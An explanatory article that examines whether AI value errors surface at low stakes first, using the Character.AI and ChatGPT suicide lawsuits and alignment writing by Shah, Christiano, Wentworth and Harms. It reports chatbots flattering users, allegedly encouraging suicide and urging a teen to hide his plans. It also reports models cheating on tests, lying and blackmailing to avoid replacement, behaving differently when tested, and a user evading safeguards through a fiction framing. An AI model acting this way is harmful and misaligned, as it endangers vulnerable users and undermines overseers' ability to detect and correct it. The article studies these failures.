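# Chatbot harms to vulnerable users that came to light through deaths and lawsuits

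## What does it mean for an AI's errors to show at low stakes first?

Between 2023 and 2026, lawsuits and news reports linked several chatbots to suicides, including some by teenagers, and to delusions that the chatbots had reinforced. How far the chatbots caused these harms remains in dispute. In several cases the public, and by their own account the companies, understood the problem only after someone had died or a family had sued. The cases also matter for AI safety more broadly, because much of the planning for it relies on the expectation that if training has given an AI system the wrong goals, the fault will show early, while the system can still do little damage.

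In an invented example of this kind of fault, a man writes to a chatbot late at night. His sister has not answered his messages for a week, he has concluded that his whole family is working against him, and he is about to tell them never to contact him again. A sensible friend would ask what else might explain the silence. The chatbot instead tells him that his instincts are sound and offers to help draft the message, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up.

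Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a ChatGPT update the company withdrew within days, lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the forms the sycophancy took.

The habit comes from the ordinary way companies build chatbots. Engineers first train a model on a large body of text until it predicts well which words come next. At that stage it can continue almost any text, a flatterer's as readily as a doctor's. Next the company fine-tunes the model on a broad set of good replies written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, people or automated graders score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply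 more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Engineers call these scores reward signals, and a company combines many of them. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer.

The man in the example liked his answer. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply just after reading it, and nobody checks whether he was on speaking terms with his sister six months later. Most of the time users approve of replies that help them, and training on approval does no harm. But when users like a reply that doesn't help them, training still reinforces it, because it measures only approval. OpenAI concedes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

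A *value error* is a trained tendency to pursue something other than what the developer intends, such as the user's approval instead of the user's good. It differs from a lack of knowledge or ability, as when a chatbot gives out the wrong telephone number for a crisis line. The chatbot in the example was probably able to give cautious advice. If a third party told the same model the same story and asked what a cautious friend would advise, it would quite likely give that advice.

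*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), draws a similar distinction between "mistakes", where a system causes harm without realising it, and "misalignment", where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper counts a learned "instinctive" bias as knowing, so flattery can qualify as misalignment even without malice. The distinction matters for forecasting because more capable models should make fewer mistakes, and the paper lists better capabilities among the remedies for them. More capable models won't necessarily have fewer value errors, and their flattery may just be harder to catch. The two kinds of error can look the same from outside. If a chatbot carries on cheerfully after a sign that its user is suicidal, it may have failed to detect the sign, or training may have taught it that warm, unbroken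 conversation scores well.

How much harm a chatbot's error does depends largely on who is using it. A *companion chatbot* is one its maker sells as a friend, partner or character, like those on Character.AI. An *assistant chatbot*, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose tool that some people also use for emotional support. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of even a year earlier. A *vulnerable user* is someone whose age, mental illness, isolation or acute distress makes a bad reply more dangerous to them than to most people. Many readers would dismiss the message about the sister, but someone at the start of a psychotic episode might take it as confirmation.

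### The claim and the people who hold it

*Low-stakes discovery* is the claim that people will notice and correct value errors while the harm they do is still small and reversible. It needs four premises:

1. A system with wrong values acts on them while it is still weak.
2. The harm it does at that stage is small, or people can reverse it.
3. People notice the harm and trace it to the system.
4. Developers correct the error before the stakes rise.

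The practice associated with this claim is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive systems to the public and using what goes wrong with each to correct the next. A company can also have other reasons for doing this, such as revenue, but the safety argument for it depends on all four premises.

Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, made this claim in August 2019, when he was still a doctoral student. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he thought it likely that AI systems would have failures that humanity survives before they had any that it does not, and added that "presumably we will learn from that". He guessed, very roughly, at a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who already worry about the far future. His main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual,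 with problems corrected along the way. As evidence that researchers do learn, he pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that followed when someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. He acknowledged that people who disagreed with him expected developers to "fix the surface-level problem and then just redeploy it".

OpenAI made it company policy to expect an AI's errors to show at low stakes first. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, says the reason for releasing weaker systems first is to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally as smart as people or smarter.) The company wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in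 a lab". The first text is mainly about society's choices, and the second is mostly about the unforeseen ways people use and abuse the product. Neither is mainly about errors in an AI's values.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, is broader. It counts an AI as misaligned if its behaviour is out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", and it treats progress as a continuous series in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety," the company wrote, contrasting this with its caution over GPT-2, an early language model that it had at first withheld. It added that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy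 research, that the post tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection has some force against the whole practice of learning about safety through release, because if a company finds out what is wrong with a model by releasing it, not knowing becomes a reason to release.

Google DeepMind's version is narrower. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test their safety methods as systems improve and find which assumptions fail. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. They also do not rely on learning from humanity-scale harms after they happen, because developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild".

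The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Jan Leike of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that several leading models of early 2025 cheated on programming tests or lied, and that most would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic tracks such behaviour by having one model try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the transcript. Over six months of 2025 the scores improved a great deal, and on one family of problems, which included the blackmail, misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0". Here a value error appeared early, was noticed and was corrected. But the improvement was measured in staged tests, where blackmail hurts nobody, so it is weaker evidence about faults that emerge over months of private conversation. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and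 understand what the models produce.

### Low stakes for whom?

These texts use the idea of low stakes without defining it precisely. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people "care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, no single decision does irrecoverable harm, and people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

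The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that the choice of one output can make. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can train the system on what has just happened. Let T be the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is a system whose total loss, compared with a system that has the right values, stays within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}),$$

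that is, at most proportional to ρk√T. With four times as many decisions the permitted total doubles, so the average loss per decision halves. The guarantee means something only where ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small beside everything at stake.

The formula is less reassuring for chatbots than it looks. It measures delay in decisions, and a popular chatbot makes many of them. At ten million replies a day, for example, a month's delay means 300 million replies under the old training. The bound also permits early losses as long as they become a small share of the total, which does not help the people who suffered them.

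"Stakes" can mean what one user can lose through a conversation, up to and including their life, or what everyone can lose, up to and including the ability to correct AI systems at all. OpenAI places risks along the same range, from those "affecting one person" to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". When a chatbot replies to a suicidal person, the stakes are as high as they can be for that person but very low for humanity. A death is irreversible for the person and their family, but developers can still retrain the model. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of such a case and still disagree about whether the error showed at low stakes, because they are using the word in different senses.

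Christiano's definition also leaves open how to find a good training objective. He set rare disasters aside to isolate that problem, and his argument that retraining is enough assumes a perfect objective. Retraining fixes behaviour only if the scores favour the right replies, so if thumbs-ups produced the flattery, training on more of them will not remove it.

### Wentworth's doubt

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the best-known case against relying on trial and error, alignment researcher John Wentworth grants that humanity probably survives advanced AI if people can try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He therefore looks at how that loop might break. His readers already knew it could break through a sudden leap in capability that allows no second attempt, or through an AI that behaves well in order to deceive. He thinks some more mundane failures are more robust.

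Wentworth argues that training on human ratings can hide problems. It fixes some faults and makes the rest harder to see, because it favours replies whose faults the raters systematically overlook. Similarly, if a software executive pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard, the programs soon fail silently and customers are no better off. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and it happens in weak AI systems too. Sycophancy fits the description well, since the person giving the thumbs-up is the one whom the reply has misled.

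Errors can also go unnoticed at low stakes because people don't know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people showed only after decades of large-scale use. No laboratory test would have caught it. Wentworth also borrows Christiano's worry that developers get what they measure, with a contrast that applies to chatbots: "Improving my reported life satisfaction, vs. actually helping me live a good life."

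A critic might say that organisations hide problems all the time and the world goes on. Wentworth agrees. "Sometimes important problems become public knowledge when a disaster occurs," he writes, and people have survived this because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century capabilities. In terms of the two senses of stakes, discovery has often come too late for the people hurt, but early enough for humanity to survive.

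Max Harms, another alignment researcher, finds this too confident. Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether very careful people could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and work towards one that fully does. He reduces Wentworth's obstacles to capability jumps, deception and confusion about the target, and gives them a 25%, 50% and 70% chance of causing ruin. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) gives about an 11% chance of avoiding all three. Harms therefore also expects the method to fail, but he denies that anyone can know it will. He argues that imperfect tests are still evidence, as when a pupil keeps passing harder algebra exams.

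In the comments on Harms's essay, Wentworth replied that people who measure a stand-in for what they care about are usually not measuring what they think they are. He made an exception for markets, where feedback can work if enough customers can recognise a problem. Chatbots probably don't fall under that exception, because sycophancy influences the customer's own judgement.

### What would count against each premise

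The premise that a weak AI already acts on its wrong values would be less convincing if an AI behaved well until it grew stronger, or only while it was being tested. Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that he still expected to "see many of the problems in advance", but he could imagine an AI doing nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and he regarded success with today's models as weak evidence about later ones. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano telling a Toronto audience in November 2026 that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested". An error can also go unseen without the AI hiding it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes models that fail to apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more guarded in tone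 than the company was in 2025, and believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The evidence that would disprove the premise that early harm is small or reversible depends on whether "stakes" means the stakes for one person or for humanity. If it means the stakes for one person, a single death caused by an error in an AI's values is a counterexample, though showing that the error caused the death takes more than showing that the person had been talking to a chatbot. If it means the stakes for humanity, a counterexample would be losing the power to correct AI systems, or a slow, widespread harm like that from leaded petrol.

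People can notice a harm without tracing it to a chatbot. A family may see a son withdraw over several months and have half a dozen explanations before anyone reads his conversations. The *recognition lag* is the time between a harm and its public attribution to a chatbot's behaviour. A long lag counts against the third premise, and so does learning of the chatbot's role from a court filing when the developer's own monitoring could have revealed it. The lag matters most when it is longer than the time between releases, because the developer may then build the next model with the same fault.

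Correction fails most plainly when a developer knows of an error and leaves it in place. It also fails if a repair removes the form of the error that testers look for, but the tendency survives in longer conversations or returns with the next model. Even a repair that works today may rely on a method that won't last. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks that better graders and fixes for models that game their scores will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, under control.

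Shah qualifies his claim with "likely" and "many of the problems", and he has never promised that every error will show early. One bad case therefore cannot refute it, but a series of cases could, especially if the errors were easy to detect. Flattery should be easy to detect, because it appears in plain text, in conversations that the chatbot's developer can often store and search.

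## What happened in the Character.AI cases?

The conversations in the Character.AI cases were also plain text, and only the users and the company could read them. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Much of what is known about its early years comes from the plaintiff's side of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), a lawsuit Megan Garcia filed in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia alleges that Google had refused, on safety grounds, to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers. She also quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that he wanted to reach customers "as quickly as possible and let people figure out what it's good for". Shazeer was describing release as a way to find uses for a product, but the safety argument for iterative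 deployment depends on release also revealing the product's faults.

### How the app works

Users of Character.AI chat with "characters", such as celebrities, therapists or figures from films and games. Anyone can make one by writing a name, a short description, a greeting and, optionally, sample dialogue. The company's language model uses this text as context and writes everything the character says after the greeting. Creators can share a character publicly, but they never see other people's conversations with it. Users can also invent a persona for themselves, so a conversation is often a role-play in which both sides have made-up names.

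The two sides disagree about who is responsible for what a character says. In The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), a company spokesperson says that users generate almost all the characters. The families answer that the company's model writes the characters' words. To show this, Garcia's lawyers made their own characters in 2024. They instructed one never to tell a story, but it told one as soon as a tester asked. Another supplied a list of swear words despite instructions never to swear. A few trials by one side's lawyers can't show how often characters break their instructions, but they illustrate a tendency to please the user.

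By 2025 Character.AI had about 20 million users, and the company believed that more than half were about 28 or younger. The company did not say how many were children. Until the summer of 2024, Apple's App Store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and up.

According to Garcia, Character.AI's safeguards in 2023 and 2024 were weak. The company took users' word for their date of birth. It reminded them in small type that everything the characters said was made up, but a character called Mental Health Helper told a tester posing as a 13-year-old that it was a real person. A filter blocked replies that broke the company's guidelines. It was triggered eight times in a test of just under an hour in August 2024, but sexual replies still got through. Suicidal users had even less protection. The Washington Post points out that Facebook, TikTok and Google had for years shown helpline details to people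 who typed certain phrases. Character.AI added a similar pop-up only around October 2024.

### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. According to his mother, he had become withdrawn by early summer and had left the school basketball team. Later that year he was spending his snack money on the $9.99 monthly subscription and kept arriving late at school because he could not wake up. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and advised him to spend less time on social media. The therapist did not know Setzer used Character.AI.

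Most of his conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without her. The character told him it loved him and engaged in sexual role-play with him. Garcia alleges that after he wrote about suicide, it kept returning to the subject, asked whether he had a plan, and answered one of his doubts with "That's not a reason not to go through with it." In another exchange, he promised the character that he would keep living so that they could be together again. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida later quoted that exchange in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

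On 23 February 2024, after he got in trouble at school, his parents took away his phone and planned to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it five days later. In his last messages, he promised to come home to the character, then asked what would happen if he came right then. The character replied, "please do my sweet king", and he died that evening.

That last reply is ambiguous. Within the story, "come home" could mean a lover's return, and the model may have failed to detect what he meant. The earlier exchange about a plan is harder to explain this way because its subject was explicit. The evidence is also incomplete, because users can rewrite a character's replies and some of the surviving ones are labeled "edited". Garcia concedes that she cannot tell what the originals were, but she believes the company can.

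Garcia sued on 22 October 2024, nearly eight months after her son's death. Character.AI promised a stricter model for users under 18, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. In court, it argued that the Constitution protects the characters' output as speech, that the app is a service, not a product, and that it had no special relationship with Setzer that would create a legal duty towards him.

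In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Garcia (2025) accused chatbot companies of hooking children on purpose, with a sycophancy that "constantly mirrors and validates their emotions". If that is true of Character.AI, its model behaved as the company intended, and the fault was not a value error in the strict sense. It was a value error if the company wanted an engaging storyteller but training produced a flatterer. It is unclear from the public evidence which happened.

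### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died on 8 November 2023, sixteen weeks before Setzer, but her case did not become public for almost two years. She had downloaded the app that August and confided in Hero, a character from the video game *Omori*. The Washington Post viewed 300 pages of the conversations. Hero told her that she was a good friend and didn't deserve to be ignored. It suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and it advised her to keep the therapy appointment her mother had made. When she said she was going to write a suicide letter, Hero told her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I."

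In the passages the Post quotes, Hero never encouraged her to die. Its replies stayed cheerful as her messages grew darker, and it offered its own company as the remedy. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, allege that it repeatedly encouraged her to return to the app and never directed her to a helpline or alerted anyone, although she wrote almost daily about harming herself. This failure is less overt than the one Garcia alleges, and a filter that looks for forbidden content would probably pass every quoted line. The parents' suit also alleges conduct that such a filter should have caught, including sexual conversations.

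Juliana died about a week before the appointment. The police found Character.AI open on her phone, but the family didn't receive the police report until six months later, and Montoya associated the app with her daughter's interest in anime. In 2025 she turned to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represents Garcia. One of its lawyers already knew about Setzer, who had died after Juliana, and this helped bring her death to light. The lawyer noticed that both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, and a technician then recovered the chats from Juliana's phone.

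The docket in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) shows that the parents sued on 15 September 2025, a day before their lawyers announced the suit. Character.AI declined to comment on potential litigation but said it took users' safety "very seriously". Google, which the family also sued, said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

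### The children who survived

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024). One mother, known as A.F., alleges that chatbot characters led her 17-year-old son to harm himself and discouraged him from seeking help. She also alleges that one character described killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his time online. Her son has autism, she told the Senate in *Testimony of A.F* (2025). The other family's child was 11. Google replied, in Michigan Public (2024), that it is a separate company from Character.AI and that "user safety is a top concern for us".

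The New York case concerns a girl whom the court papers call Nina, aged 14 according to the Post. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), her mother read about Setzer's death in December 2024 and blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care. She survived, and her lawyers say she is back to her old self. As in the Florida case, the crisis came after an adult had cut off access. Two cases can't show that losing the app caused either crisis, but they suggest that switching a chatbot off may not undo the harm, even when someone notices it in time.

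### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Google remained a defendant, both as the alleged supplier of a component and for allegedly aiding Character.AI. Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Setzer while his mother was not present. The ruling did not establish what had happened to Setzer, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

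The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech and, in many decisions, the public's right to receive it. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who were not allowed to buy from it. But the company still had to show that a character's output is speech. It compared the characters to video games and social media, which courts protect, but Conway said it had not explained how they were alike or why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech.

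Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out a human choice when it removes posts because its owner wants to exclude a message. She doubted whether the same is true when the owner lets an AI decide for itself what is hateful. Conway thought a character's output was more like the second example, and she was "not prepared" to call it speech "at this stage".

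Courthouse News reported that the judge had ruled that language models are not speech, which overstates what she wrote. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the constitutional question "only a cursory analysis".

Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks or humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expresses. Sycophancy is hard to classify this way because training builds it into the model, yet it appears only in the words the app produces. Some scholars would rather not apply strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to such cases. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that strict liability rests on the assumption that courts can weigh every consequence,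 and that it may discourage systems that do more good than harm.

### The settlement

A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. The agreement was in principle and still needed final terms and a court's approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026).

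No jury had decided whether the characters contributed to either death, and no judge had found the app defective. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be costly and embarrassing even if it won, so the agreement is weak evidence about what happened. A trial could have made public what the company's staff knew, which replies its training rewarded, and what the edited messages had originally said. According to Garcia's complaint, the company had described a "closed-loop strategy" of feeding data from users' chats back into training. If the company did this, conversations that kept lonely teenagers typing may have trained later models to keep such users chatting even longer, though whether that happened remains unknown.

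### What the company changed, and when

In about July 2024, after both deaths but before anyone sued, the company raised the app's age rating in Apple's store to 17 and over. Garcia believes that it also altered its filters at around that time. The company announced the helpline pop-up on the day she filed her suit, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, or one day later, according to the Post.

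| Date | Deaths and legal action | Changes by Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Peralta dies | |
| February 2024 | Setzer dies | |
| About July 2024 | | Apple age rating rises from 12+ to 17+ |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Helpline pop-up; promise of a stricter model for under-18s |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue | Separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | | Weekly activity reports for parents |
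| September 2025 | Peralta's parents and two other families sue | |
| November 2025 | | End of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Settlement in principle; Kentucky sues | |

The timing alone can't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes, since a company may work on a feature for months before announcing it. But helpline pop-ups were already familiar technology, so a technical delay is a poor explanation for why the service lacked one for its first two years.

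Character.AI made its largest change on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. The three new suits had been filed six weeks earlier, within days of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots and children. The company said regulators and the press had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls work perfectly. Unlike the earlier measures, this one treated the conversations themselves as a possible danger to minors. It protected minors by removing them from the chats, but it would not change a model's tendency to flatter an isolated adult.

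The Commonwealth of Kentucky (2026) sued Character.AI and both founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing. It was the first chatbot-harm case by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. It also alleges that the app lacks meaningful age checks and effective filters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The company had barred minors from open-ended chat six weeks before the suit, but the ban works only if the company can tell who is a minor. The families' settlement does not bind Kentucky, whose case could still make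 the company's internal records public.

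## What happened in the ChatGPT suicide cases?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for help with homework in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, in the first known suit to blame ChatGPT for a suicide. The fullest public account of his conversations is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, wrote to win the case, and OpenAI disputes what it shows.

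### From homework to confiding

Adam's early questions were about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs, California's rules for teenage drivers and which degree would get him into medical school. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt no happiness, and felt nothing even though his dog and grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. His parents object that it did not suggest a mental health professional, though on its own the reply is one a kind friend might have given.

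The later exchanges are harder to defend. When Adam wrote that it calmed him to know he could end his life, ChatGPT allegedly told him that many anxious people find solace in similar thoughts. He had earlier told it that he lived for his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

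In another exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This may be the most serious of the quoted exchanges, because Adam was describing a way for his family to save him.

The Raines also allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, and that it kept talking to him after he sent photographs of injuries. They say that five days before he died, it told him he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. In the final conversation, before dawn on 11 April, he made his intention clear, and ChatGPT's reply included the words "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it."

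Sewell Setzer's last message to his Character.AI character was ambiguous, so the model may have misread it. A misreading is much less plausible here, if the quotation is accurate and the surrounding messages don't change its meaning.

OpenAI had Adam's conversations all along, but his parents found them only when they searched his devices after his death. Without that discovery, their lawyers write, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". The case became public about four and a half months after he died, compared with almost eight months for Setzer and nearly two years for Juliana Peralta.

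### The flagged messages

OpenAI runs moderation software that estimates how likely a message or image is to contain self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to Edelson PC, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user for later conversations, had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". By March he was spending almost four hours a day on it.

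The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The flags are better evidence, though slightly more than half had confidence scores of 50% or lower. A reviewer who looked only at the most confident flags would have seen 23 in about seven months, in conversations that eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. The weekly increase in flags is more telling, because a reviewer could have seen it without interpreting any single message correctly.

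The software also failed on the last image Adam uploaded, on the morning he died, which it scored 0% for self-harm risk. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations instead of single messages, and that this "would have revealed textbook warning signs". They do not claim that anyone at OpenAI ran such an analysis or read the flagged messages at the time. If nobody did, OpenAI had recorded the danger but no person knew about it, which is not enough for low-stakes discovery.

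The Raines contend that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT stop. The chatbot refuses to reproduce song lyrics or the full text of a copyrighted book, and it once refused Adam's request for a picture of a public figure. These refusals show that OpenAI can make ChatGPT decline a request. But a request for a book is easy to recognise and harmless to refuse, while ending a conversation with a suicidal person might leave them worse off.

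### OpenAI's instructions to the chatbot

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, its rules required the chatbot to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, according to the complaint. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, the company published new rules. Under these rules, ChatGPT should give users who raised suicide "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood", should not change the subject or leave the conversation, and should avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

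Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. His parents link the increase to the rule change, but a boy in growing distress might have written more even without it.

There are decent reasons to tell a chatbot not to abandon someone who mentions suicide. If ChatGPT kept talking because OpenAI had told it to, its persistence was not a value error, though the instruction may have been bad. But ChatGPT also allegedly discouraged him from letting his family find out. Nothing in the rules quoted by the Raines called for that, and it fits a model that had learned in training to seek the user's attachment or approval.

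The Raines say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that their son's death was "not a glitch". Their case is stronger if people at OpenAI chose the behaviour, so their lawyers have a reason to present a tendency that emerged in training as a deliberate decision.

The Raines allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time. They also quote him at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, defending iterative deployment as a way of "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Altman was answering a question about the departure of safety researchers, and he may have meant the stakes for humanity rather than for individual users.

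Besides damages, the family wants the court to order changes to the product, including mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations that discuss methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he started using it.

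OpenAI's filing adds details that the Raines' account leaves out or plays down. Adam said he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, who ignored him. He also got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as developing a fictional character. All Global News reports that OpenAI also pointed to a history of depression and to a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts.

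OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safety measures. aggregoctt's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company cited a help page warning users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" and had not explained the last hours of Adam's life.

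The evidence of earlier risk is the strongest part of this defence. If Adam had been suicidal for years, nobody can assume that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But the chatbot may still have made a difference, since a bad reply is most likely to hurt someone already at risk.

The 100 directions to seek help also distinguish this case from those against Character.AI, which had no helpline pop-up when Setzer and Peralta died. OpenAI says ChatGPT had the standard safeguard and used it repeatedly. According to Fortune (2025), the Raines say the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Both accounts can be true of the same conversations. A helpline number is less useful if the chatbot then invites the user to keep confiding in it, and OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

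The terms of use may help OpenAI in court, but they are a poor safety measure because a contract is unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager. If he could get past the warnings by claiming to write fiction, they were probably too weak, even if doing so broke the terms.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had both worked on Megan Garcia's case, filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin sued on their own behalf, mainly over delusions they say ChatGPT caused.

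Shamblin's parents, Kirk and Alicia, allege that ChatGPT caused their son's delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts, and that he died as a result. He was an adult, so the age checks and parental controls that the Raines ask for would not have protected him.

The Shamblins' suit also goes further legally than the Raines'. It relies partly on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking certain laws is itself evidence of negligence. All four of the November suits over deaths invoke a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. According to the lawyers' memorandum, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), only the Shamblins also invoke the state's manslaughter law. It is hard to show that a chatbot acted deliberately, so this theory probably depends on what people at OpenAI knew and chose.

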